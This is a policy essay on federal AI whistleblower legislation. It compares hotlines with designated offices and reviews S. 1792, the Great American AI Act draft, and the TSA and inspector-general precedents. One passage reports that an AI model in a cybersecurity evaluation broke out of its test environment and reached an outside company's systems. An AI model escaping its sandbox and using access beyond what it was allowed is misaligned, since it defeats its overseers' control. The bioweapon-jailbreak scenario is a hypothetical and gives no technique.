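# Hotline or designated office: how federal AI whistleblower law could receive reports of risk

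## What is a formal reporting process, and what do AI workers have without one?

A whistleblower is a person with inside access to an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone who can act on it. A formal reporting process is a route, set up by law, for sending those reports (legally called disclosures) to government officials, who handle them under stated rules. Congress has told agencies to create such processes for railways and other surface transport, but not for artificial intelligence (AI), although several bills would protect AI workers from punishment for speaking up. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, published in 2025 by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, argues that any federal AI bill should include a reporting process as well.

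The Institute gives the example of a company whose internal safety tests show that a new model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, which no statute or regulation forbids. One of the company's evaluators who ran the tests wants the government to know.

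Telling her managers probably won't help if they saw the results and went ahead. She could write to a member of Congress, a journalist, or a federal agency, though she would have to guess which agency. But whoever opens her message may have no duty to record it, no colleague who can interpret a biosecurity evaluation, and no idea where to send it next.

(The example puts her on the developer's payroll. Outside organisations also test models before release, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that their staff may fall outside the leading federal bill, the Act of that name.)

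### Protection, complaint and channel

Much of the debate about AI whistleblowers concerns protection from retaliation, which bars a company from firing, demoting or harassing an evaluator because she reported a risk in a model. If the company does so anyway, she can file a complaint seeking her job back or money. Neither the protection nor the complaint addresses the risk she reported. Her test results still have to reach someone who can act on them, which is the purpose of a reporting channel.

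In aviation, the process for handling retaliation is separate from the process for handling safety problems. A federal statute forbids retaliation against workers who raise air safety concerns. According to Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, a worker whose employer retaliates has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. The Federal Aviation Administration handles the safety problem itself. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of John Barnett, a whistleblower at Boeing, and another three years passed before lawyers took his deposition. A proceeding that slow might eventually compensate an AI evaluator who faced retaliation, but it would not help against a model that is already on sale.

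Congress could therefore write excellent protections and still leave nobody to receive her results. In April 2025, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute sent California's working group on frontier AI (the most capable models) comments on its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They wrote that protecting whistleblowers is only one policy tool, and that it is perhaps even more important that the government handles the information properly once it arrives (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). By default, they expected "no clear chain of command" for processing it or getting it to decision makers. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) give equal importance to protections and to an agency with the power to act on what whistleblowers report.

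### The law she could rely on today

No single federal statute covers whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry. Workers in aviation, food safety, nuclear power, mining and the railways each have their own law, but AI workers don't. Some of these laws protect only workers who report that an employer broke federal rules. The railway statute also protects a worker who reports, in good faith, "a hazardous safety or security condition". If Congress had written that phrase into a law covering AI developers, the evaluator would have a decent claim.

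Some AI workers have tried to use securities law instead. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, that the company's agreements unlawfully discouraged them from reporting to federal authorities. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees also argued that a company misleads its investors if it fails to keep its public safety commitments. But Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company made no safety commitments, it could develop a dangerous model and its workers would have no securities violation to report.

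State law matters more in practice, and California's matters most, because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. *California Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026) covers a wide range of recipients. A worker can go to a government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The limit lies in the subject of the report: the worker needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The evaluator has no violation to point to. (The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials has the same limit, so handing over the test results could expose her to a lawsuit as well.)

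California has since narrowed this gap with SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026 and protects certain workers at the largest developers when they report catastrophic risk. The evaluator might well qualify, but most AI workers would not, as whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg complain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

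Court decisions also provide some protection. Forty-four states recognise a "public policy" exception to an employer's freedom to fire people, and the Institute thinks that whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety. Wilson and colleagues are less hopeful, because courts have required the whistleblower to name a specific statutory violation. Either way, the evaluator would risk her job without knowing how a court would rule on the facts of her case.

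The federal Whistleblower Protection Act offers an established alternative to the lawbreaking test. It protects a government employee who reasonably believes that a disclosure is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. Illinois applies almost the same words to every employee in the state, and New York has a similar rule. Courts have not read the standard as requiring a catastrophe, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. But Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expect that it would not cover fears of highly speculative future harms. The standard seems to fit the evaluator, who has results for a model that the public can use, rather than a colleague with only a general dread of the next model.

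The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bring this standard to AI companies nationwide, but it was still pending in autumn 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Until it or a similar law passes, workers' protection depends largely on where they work. State law clearly addresses the situation of an evaluator in a Chicago office, but an evaluator in San Francisco may not be covered by SB 53.

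In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body.

### What insiders said they lacked

People in the AI industry called for a reporting channel before Congress took up the idea. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. On 4 June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which six of the thirteen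 signed anonymously.

Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Some of them also feared retaliation.

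Better protection would address most of that, but the signatories also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which employees could raise concerns with the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that once an adequate process existed, people should raise concerns through it first, but said employees should remain free to go to the public until then. They addressed these requests to AI companies, which can set up a hotline to their own boards but cannot require a regulator to read the reports it receives.

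Later testimony suggests that the gap exists partly because workers don't know what channels are available. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee from an anonymous survey who "had no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government and believed that using them would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another respondent thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for something urgent, but would have preferred a more structured channel. In the interviews behind *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, many insiders did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One found it uncomfortable even to ask. These few accounts were gathered by people who campaign for whistleblowers, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Still, they make it hard to assume that someone in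 the evaluator's position would find the right official on her own.

### The Institute's proposal

The Institute for Law & AI would accept either a hotline set up by Congress or a single government office with the job of taking in AI workers' reports, processing them and "perhaps responding" to them. Congress could leave the design of the process to an agency. In the railway and surface transport statutes that the Institute takes as models, Congress directed an agency to write regulations for a process through which workers can report "security problems, deficiencies, or vulnerabilities".

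The main benefit, in the Institute's view, is a convenient default place to report. Many people with valuable information never come forward, and each bit of uncertainty or friction deters a few more. With one advertised point of contact, the evaluator no longer has to work out which part of the government deals with AI models that have dangerous knowledge of biology.

A formal process also needs secure handling, because her report might have to describe how to get past the model's safeguards and what the model will explain without them. That information is both dangerous and commercially valuable. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. The Institute suggests that an official channel could ease some of the industry's worry about leaks, especially if the law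 protected only reports made through it, though whether it should do so is contested.

The remaining benefit of naming a recipient in law is assurance, since the whistleblower then has some reason to think that the information will reach the body best equipped to respond. I expect this to matter a good deal to someone weighing the risk to her career, and there is some evidence that it does. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers from 15 industries and found that doubt about whether anyone would act was a deterrent in at least 40% of cases. Half of the whistleblowers took their first report outside the organisation, and more than 80% had gone outside it by their last report. The sample is small, leans towards famous cases, and includes only people who eventually reported, so it cannot show how many gave up.

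Bullock and Arnold think a formal reporting process would also benefit the government. Nobody knows which risks future AI systems will pose, so they see value in building the capacity to receive and respond to new information before the government needs to.

The Institute bases its argument on how a reporting channel should work, without a record of one working for AI. Its essay was written when California's SB 53 was still a bill, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of the enacted law's 50, so its description of a California evaluator with no protection is partly out of date. The case for a federal channel doesn't depend on her lacking state protection, since state law cannot control how a federal agency handles her report.

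### Hotline and office, by function

A hotline is an intake point (a telephone line, web form or inbox) that records reports and passes them on. A designated office is a named government unit with a legal duty to receive and assess reports, and sometimes to do more. A telephone number is enough to make reporting convenient, but assurance depends on who receives the report and what the law requires of them.

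| Function | What it involves | Hotline | Designated office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Record the report and protect the sender's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Assess | Judge how credible and urgent the report is, and what it concerns | Only enough to route it | Yes |
| Refer | Pass the report to a body with power to act | Yes, its main task | Yes, where the office lacks that power |
| Investigate | Gather evidence beyond the report itself | No | In some designs |
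| Answer | Tell the sender what happened | An acknowledgement at most | In some designs |

These are points on a scale, and the Institute's phrase "perhaps responding" leaves open how far along it Congress should go. Beri and Baker define a whistleblower programme near the far end, as a central office that receives, processes and investigates tips and offers whistleblowers incentives such as payment or protection. The designs are also easy to combine. An office can receive reports through a hotline, and one hotline can send reports to several offices.

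The duties of the body that receives reports therefore matter more than whether it is called a hotline or an office. For example, whoever assesses the evaluator's report has to recognize that a transcript of a jailbroken model discussing pathogens is more urgent than other complaints in the queue, and a call handler with a general script may not. This is why Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI disclosures to have technical expertise or ready access to it, along with secure systems, a way to report anonymously, and deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving feedback. A hotline could meet several of these requirements if the body running it had the necessary staff, but an office without that staff would meet few of them.

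Incident reporting differs from both designs because the company itself tells the government about failures of its systems. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill of June 2026, would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even with that requirement, the government might never receive the evaluator's information. Nobody has yet misused the model, so there may be no incident to report, and the company that would file the report is the one that decided to go ahead with the release. Bullock and Arnold imagine a developer that goes further and misrepresents its safety tests in public. An official with only the company's account would have little reason to doubt it until an employee sent in the results.

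## Where would the bills before Congress send a report?

The leading federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would let the evaluator take her test results to a long list of officials but would not require any of them to act on the results. Its sponsor is Republican Senator Chuck Grassley, and three of its five co-sponsors are Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), H.R. 3460, which lists the same recipients.

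The bill is short, with a title, some definitions and one operative section, on retaliation. It lists the people a worker may tell without losing her legal protection. It doesn't require any agency to open a hotline, name an office or write rules for a reporting process, as Congress did for railways.

### Who may receive a disclosure

The bill protects a worker who reports outside the company to "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", any "regulatory or law enforcement agency", or any member or committee of Congress. She may also report inside the company to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate, end or otherwise address the misconduct. The bill also protects her if she starts, assists or testifies in an investigation by an agency, the Justice Department or Congress.

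The evaluator may approach these people in any order. She could go to the FBI on the day she finished her tests, without telling her managers first, and would not lose protection for choosing that recipient.

Some of the categories fit AI badly, though. The bill does not define "the appropriate regulatory official," and it is hard to say who that would be, because no federal agency has the general job of regulating frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that works on testing and standards for AI, has relevant expertise, but it writes voluntary guidance and is not clearly a regulatory or law enforcement agency. If an evaluator sent her results there, her employer might later argue that she had told the wrong part of the government.

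It is also unclear whether the bill covers reports to state officials. It doesn't restrict "agency" to federal agencies, but Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to add state regulators and state attorneys general to the list, which suggests they don't think the current wording clearly includes these officials. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI law. As written, it covers only violations of federal law, so a worker who reported only that her employer had broken California's SB 53 would have no federal protection.

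Company boards raise a smaller version of the same problem. The people who signed the 2024 open letter wanted a way to report to their directors, but an outside director may not count as someone "working for the employer". The list does not include journalists, academic researchers or the general public.

The bill's operative section only restricts employers and sets out how the Labor Department and the courts should handle a worker's claim against one. The bill does not require the recipient of a report to acknowledge it, assess it, store it securely, hide the sender's name or forward it to somebody better placed to act. A Senate aide, or an FBI agent unfamiliar with jailbreaks, could file the evaluator's letter unread without breaking any rule in the bill.

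### What the Labor Department would do

The Labor Department becomes involved only after an employer has retaliated. A worker who has lost her job over a disclosure may file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal district court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she can get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages.

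The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar employers from punishing people who report concerns, but it would not create a new place to send reports. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), refers to "employment protections" for people who make disclosures. Legal 500 describes the bill less exactly, as aiming to "create safe pathways for reporting concerns" about public safety and national security, which could lead a reader to expect a new place to report.

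If the evaluator sent her test results to the Labor Department, the bill would probably protect her, since the department is a regulatory agency. But the department's investigators would have no instruction to look into the model. Their task under the bill is to decide whether the company punished her for reporting the results.

S. 1792 borrows its complaint procedure from the aviation whistleblower statute, under which John Barnett complained about Boeing. In aviation, the Labor Department must notify both the employer and the safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, of a complaint and its allegations. S. 1792 instead requires notice to "each person named in the complaint, including the employer", and does not name an AI body to replace the aviation regulator. If an evaluator described a danger in her retaliation complaint, the department would have to notify the company but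 not anyone with the expertise to judge the danger.

The choice of committee may partly explain why the bills leave out a reporting process. The Senate bill sits with the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee and the House bill with Education and Workforce, both of which write employment law. Twenty-two groups addressed their letter supporting the bill to the Senate committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A bill that also gave duties to the Commerce Department or the FBI would fall partly under other committees' jurisdiction, and each could slow it down. Leaving out the reporting process could therefore have been a sensible way to keep the bill simple, though the sponsors have not given that reason.

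### A danger, or a failure to respond to one

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The second covers breaches of federal law connected with AI and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

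The evaluator would look to the last phrase for protection, since releasing the model broke no law. The phrase resembles the standard for government employees in the Whistleblower Protection Act. That Act protects disclosing evidence of a danger, while the standard in S. 1792 also involves the company's response to the danger.

Writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies) and a partner think tank, Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the extra words. They have found no precedent for the words in federal whistleblower law. A worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that her employer handled it badly. The bill does not define an "appropriate" response and no court has interpreted the term, so workers and their lawyers could face years of uncertainty. A company could defend itself by pointing to any response at all,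 "however cosmetic or insufficient".

The evaluator's employer might use that defence. Suppose that before the release it had added a filter that blocked the exact prompts in her report, but slightly different prompts still worked. The company would say that it had responded, while she would say that it had done nothing useful. The dispute over her dismissal would then be about how well the filter worked.

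The burden of proof is somewhat lighter than the objection implies. The bill protects a worker who reports conduct that she "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, so she should not have to prove that the response was inadequate, only have good grounds for thinking so. An evaluator who had watched her managers read the results and ship the model anyway could probably meet that standard. A more junior colleague who ran one of the tests and never heard what management decided would have a harder time.

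Timing seems a more serious problem than proof. Read literally, the wording protects a report only after a failure to respond, or at least conduct that looks like one. When the evaluator first finds that the model will help with a biological weapon, the company has not yet had a chance to respond. The bill uses the same definition for internal reports, so it might not protect her if she tells her supervisor that afternoon. It also might not cover an urgent call to the FBI the next morning.

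A sympathetic court could avoid this result, perhaps by treating a plan to release the model on schedule as the failure. But a cautious lawyer would advise the evaluator to report internally, wait, and document the company's inaction before going outside. That would in effect restore an internal-first rule, which the list of recipients appears to rule out. It would also delay the reports most useful to a government office, those that arrive before release.

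The drafters' choice has some merit. Frontier developers regularly find dangerous behaviour in their models because they test for it, and most of those findings lead to a fix. A rule based on the company's response focuses attention on cases where the company knew of the danger and did too little. But the "substantial and specific" test already screens out vague fears, and an office receiving reports could ask what the company had done about the problem. The rule's merit does not mean that a worker should lose protection because she reported before she knew how the company had responded.

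The bill has a simpler rule for security lapses. A colleague who discovered that outsiders could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could report it at once, without waiting to see how the company responded. The evaluator cannot use this rule because her jailbreak lets a user misuse the model, not acquire it.

### The evaluator under S. 1792

Suppose Congress had passed the bill before the release. It would cover the evaluator as an employee, even if she later resigned. Her managers saw her results and released the model anyway, so she has good reason to believe the company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger.

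She could then lawfully report to the Attorney General, the FBI, both of her senators, her representative and any congressional committee. She could also go to her supervisor or to a colleague with authority over releases. The law would not require the officials to do anything with her report. The Attorney General might open an inquiry, and a committee might call the company's chief executive to testify, but both would be using existing powers at their own discretion.

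So she would still have to guess which official could help. She might write to five offices to improve her chances, which would put five copies of a working jailbreak in ordinary government inboxes.

Her lawyer might also worry that the bill protects providing information only when it is a "lawful act". A confidentiality agreement should not defeat her claim, because no contract can waive her rights under the bill. But trade secret law applies even without a contract, and the bill leaves the federal trade secret immunity limited to reports of lawbreaking. A company could argue that an employee who hands over proprietary test results about a release that broke no law has not acted lawfully. A court might well reject that argument, since it would make the danger provision much less useful, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that extends the immunity to every disclosure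 under the bill.

### Channels for companies

The other main proposals in the House focus on reports from companies. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. Violations could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

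The draft would also fund staff to read the reports. It authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and lets it hire technical experts above the normal federal pay scale. CAISI would license outside auditors, and developers would have to give them sufficient access to company materials. The auditors would send their findings to CAISI and could refer violations to the Attorney General.

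This is close to the kind of staffed office that could interpret the evaluator's results. But the summary connects it to companies and auditors, and describes no route for workers. Its whistleblower section bars retaliation against employees and contractors for lawfully reporting "a violation of federal AI law". That protection is narrower than the one in Obernolte's own H.R. 3460, because it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

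Whether the draft would cover the evaluator might depend on her company's own safety framework. The draft would require large developers to publish such a framework, with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. If the framework ruled out releasing a model that gave serious help with biological weapons, releasing one would break federal law and she could report it. If the company had chosen vaguer thresholds, she might have no violation to report.

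She could also lose protection under the draft. For three years, it would override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but not laws of general application. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office counts California's frontier safety law among those the federal government would take over. If that included SB 53's whistleblower provisions, a California evaluator could lose protection for reporting a catastrophic risk and instead have protection that required a violation of federal AI law.

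The draft's sponsors later split it among the House committees with authority over its parts. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena, it would require frontier model developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The bill therefore includes a reporting channel for companies, but it is less clear whether the whistleblower section survived the split.

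In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons offered the protections in S. 1792 again, as amendment SA 6115 to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues call the two versions nearly identical. They praise the amendment for covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies, but S. 1792 already does both, so neither feature is a reason to expect a different kind of reporting channel.

Two Democratic proposals in the Senate are harder to classify. One is Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act. The other is a framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" AI risks. A plan of that kind could easily include incident reports, worker reports or both, but the label does not settle it. (A separate bill, S. 1473, concerns whistleblowers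 on export controls.)

| Proposal | Protects workers who report? | Channel with duties to handle worker reports? | Company incident channel? | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Yes, including some dangers that break no law | No | No | Not enacted |
| Defence bill amendment SA 6115 | Yes, in nearly identical terms | Apparently not | Apparently not | No sign of adoption |
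| Great American AI Act draft | Only for reports of federal AI law violations | None in the sponsor's summary | Yes, to CAISI | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Trahan reworking it |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently blocked in the Senate |
| Cantwell framework | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A framework, published in October |

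None of these proposals is known to combine a channel for companies with one for workers. A drafter who wanted both could most easily start from the Great American AI Act, which already gives CAISI money, experts and reporting deadlines. Letting workers report to CAISI too, and setting similar deadlines for its replies, would take fewer new provisions than adding an office to S. 1792.

### Progress to December 2026

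In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill evidently did not become law, since Legal 500 reported on 5 November that it "remains pending".

Warner had a similar setback at about the same time. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican objection had blocked his AI safety bill, presumably the Secure AI Development Act, although two of his bills on other subjects had passed the Senate. Wider talks had also stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, found it unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

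The defence bill looked like the better vehicle for whistleblower protection because Congress passes one every year, but submitting an amendment to it is easy. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June lists many amendments to the Senate's defence bill that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it had received them but not yet taken them up. As of 1 December, Congress was still negotiating the final text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong push, supported by the leaders of both parties in the House, to include limits on AI chip exports in the bill, but mentions no comparable push for AI whistleblowers.

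Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him because he had not agreed to her changes. Her version would require companies to report a wider range of safety incidents and disclose more about AI systems that help build new models. It would override only state laws less strict than the federal law, so a stricter California rule could survive.

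The election gave Democrats control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House. Democrats will also be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster. S. 1792 is better placed than most AI bills to reach 60 votes because its original sponsors are evenly divided between the parties.

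Committee politics could affect how a reporting channel is designed. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. A single panel could more easily write one bill covering employment protection, company incidents and the agency that receives reports. If the existing committees keep their jurisdiction over AI, they may continue to cover those subjects in separate bills.

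In the meantime, Congress may become a somewhat better place to take a report. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence community to look into AI failures as they happen. Under S. 1792, the evaluator could lawfully send her results to any of those members. But the caucus has no statutory duty to answer her, and it is set up to respond when a system malfunctions or someone compromises it. Neither has happened to her company's model.

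Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Grassley, Obernolte and Trahan will then have to reintroduce theirs to continue. When they do, they could add a recipient for reports and give it duties before the committees start work.

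## How does a hotline work, and how well do federal hotlines perform?

The smallest addition Congress could make to these bills is a hotline for AI workers. Federal agencies already run many hotlines, on subjects from transport security to defence contracts. They receive many reports, and at least one was cheap to set up. There is much less evidence about what happens to a report after it leaves the hotline.

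### From contact to closure

If an AI hotline existed, the evaluator could call it or fill in a web form. An operator or the software would record her report and give her a case number, which she could quote later to add information or ask about progress. The number would also help her prove when she had reported, which could matter if her employer fired her a month later.

A screener would then decide whether the hotline covers the evaluator's subject, how urgent her report is and who should receive it. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), which runs the Defense Department's Hotline, has a category of "priority contacts" for imminent threats, threats of harm and threats to national security. The evaluator's report might belong in that category, but the screener would have to understand it to put it there.

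I think her report would be most likely to fail at screening. A screener who mostly handles fraud will want to know which rule the company broke, and she has no rule to name. If the screener has never heard of a jailbreak, her report may look like another complaint about a chatbot's alarming answer.

If her report gets through, the hotline refers it to a body with the power to act. Officials there might investigate, send her questions, or do nothing. The hotline eventually closes the case, which can mean that someone fixed the problem, an investigator found nothing wrong, or the hotline simply sent the file elsewhere. A count of closed cases is therefore hard to interpret unless the agency explains what it means by "closed."

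### Anonymous and confidential reports

The hotline's staff must protect the evaluator's identity if she reports confidentially, and won't know it if she reports anonymously. *Protections For Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agencies in its sample use confidentiality to protect whistleblowers. It also found that, at private employers, practices that create trust may encourage employees to report, while fear of retaliation may discourage them. Workers may also worry about what their nondisclosure agreements allow, according to GAO. A hotline's web page could settle that worry in one sentence if the law behind the hotline overrides such agreements.

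When an evaluator sends an ordinary anonymous report, the screener has no way to ask her follow-up questions, such as which version of the model she tested or whether her managers saw the results.

A two-way anonymous inbox solves this problem. When the evaluator submits her report, the software gives her a random code and asks her to choose a password. Staff post their questions to the case file, and she logs in with the code to answer them without giving a name or an email address. The system works only if she checks the inbox again, and it would be unwise to do that on a work laptop, which her employer may monitor. The European Union has opened an inbox of this kind for AI reports.

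The inbox hides her name, but the report may still identify her. Suppose six people ran the biosecurity tests. The transcript she sends includes prompts she wrote and is dated from a week when two of the six were on leave. Of the other four, only she objected to the release in a meeting. If an official asks the company about that test, her managers could probably work out in an afternoon who sent the report, and they might confirm it from the company's access logs.

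A vague report that "the model is dangerous" would be safer for the whistleblower, but much easier to dismiss because it would lack the details that would persuade an expert to take her seriously.

Hotline staff could reduce the risk by asking her which details point to her before they share anything. The agency that follows up could request all of the company's recent biosecurity results, not just the set that worried her. Still, nobody can guarantee anonymity to a member of a team of six. Her managers may guess that she made the report, so she needs protection from retaliation even if the hotline works perfectly.

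### The rail and trucking precedent

In 2007, Congress added reporting provisions to the rail and trucking statutes in a law that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The Institute for Law & AI takes these provisions as its model. The rail provision, reproduced in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, leaves the regulations to the Secretary of Homeland Security and lets "any person", not only a railway worker, report a security problem. The Secretary must promptly acknowledge a report that identifies its sender, "review and consider" the information, and take "appropriate steps" to address any problem.

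Congress set no deadline for the review and did not require the Secretary to tell the sender the outcome. The process also covers only security problems, while the same statute's protection from retaliation extends to reports of hazardous safety conditions. A track worker who reports a cracked rail in good faith is therefore protected, but the required process does not cover the report because a cracked rail is a safety problem.

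The statute bars the government from disclosing "the name" of an employee who has provided information about an alleged violation, unless the employee consents in writing or the case goes to the Attorney General for enforcement. If Congress copied that rule into an AI law, it would not clearly cover the evaluator, since she has no violation to report. Even if it did, it would protect her name but not the details that could reveal it.

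The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of Homeland Security, wrote the regulation. *Reporting of Security Issues* (2011) took effect in May 2011, nearly four years after Congress ordered it. TSA used its existing Contact Center, which the public could already reach around the clock, rather than building a new channel for transport workers. The rule mainly added a receipt for reports.

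Anyone who reports a transport security problem to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) by post, web form or telephone can get a receipt by giving valid contact details. An emailed receipt includes the text of the report. A caller gets a number linked to the operator's record, which TSA planned to keep for two years. Callers who want a paper copy have to write in during that time. People who stay anonymous have no right to a receipt. TSA's rule also repeats the statutory commitment to review each report and take appropriate steps, and it directs emergencies to 911.

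When TSA estimated the rule's costs, it described how its security specialists handle calls. They decide whether the caller's concern is about transport security, route anything that needs action to the right part of TSA, and send other relevant information to contacts at sister agencies. In fiscal year 2010, these conversations averaged a little over three minutes. TSA expected calls under the rule to take about ten minutes, partly because staff would need the caller's details for the receipt.

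TSA did not expect the rule to bring in many more reports. In fiscal 2010, its Contact Center received 393 calls and 1,527 emails of the kind the rule covers. TSA assumed that the rule would increase both by a quarter, adding 98 calls and 382 emails, and that 50 people would write letters. It set aside one employee for the extra work and estimated the total cost to the agency at $82,290 a year, or about $155 for each additional report.

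Those figures were low partly because TSA had dropped a plan to publicise the process widely. Homeland Security had since launched its "See Something, Say Something" campaign for the general public. TSA now expected most reports under the rule to come from transport employees who wanted documentation "in the event they may need it in the future", for example to support a retaliation claim. Such documentation helps the worker but does not get the security problem fixed.

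Only an airline and an aviation trade association commented on the draft rule. One of them doubted that untrained people could identify true vulnerabilities in commercial aviation, and TSA replied that it would evaluate the reports itself. An AI company might raise the same doubt about an AI hotline, but the objection would be less plausible when the person reporting is someone the company pays to test its models.

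The rule remains in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, but there seems to be no public count of the reports that rail or trucking workers have made under it, or of the problems that TSA has fixed as a result. TSA's *Intent to Request Extension From OMB of One Current Public Collection* (2025) estimates that the agency will receive 245,878 electronic submissions a year, but that total combines security reports with complaints, compliments, requests for help at checkpoints and questions about what passengers may carry. The paperwork that covers the security form is titled "TSA Customer Comment Card", and TSA presents the form as a way for passengers to report suspicious activities and threats.

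The precedent is weaker than it first appears because Congress ordered a reporting process, and an agency that already had a call centre complied mostly by confirming receipt of reports. If Congress used the same wording in an AI bill, the Commerce Department could comply by adding an automatic reply to its general enquiries inbox.

### Inspector general hotlines

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, run hotlines for reports of fraud, waste and misconduct, and they publish more about their results than TSA does. The Defense Department's hotline is a useful example because of its size. Its inspector general counts 22,341 contacts and 9,609 cases that staff referred internally or to the department for action, which is 43 cases for every 100 contacts. These figures come from a 2026 fact sheet that does not state the period they cover, probably a year.

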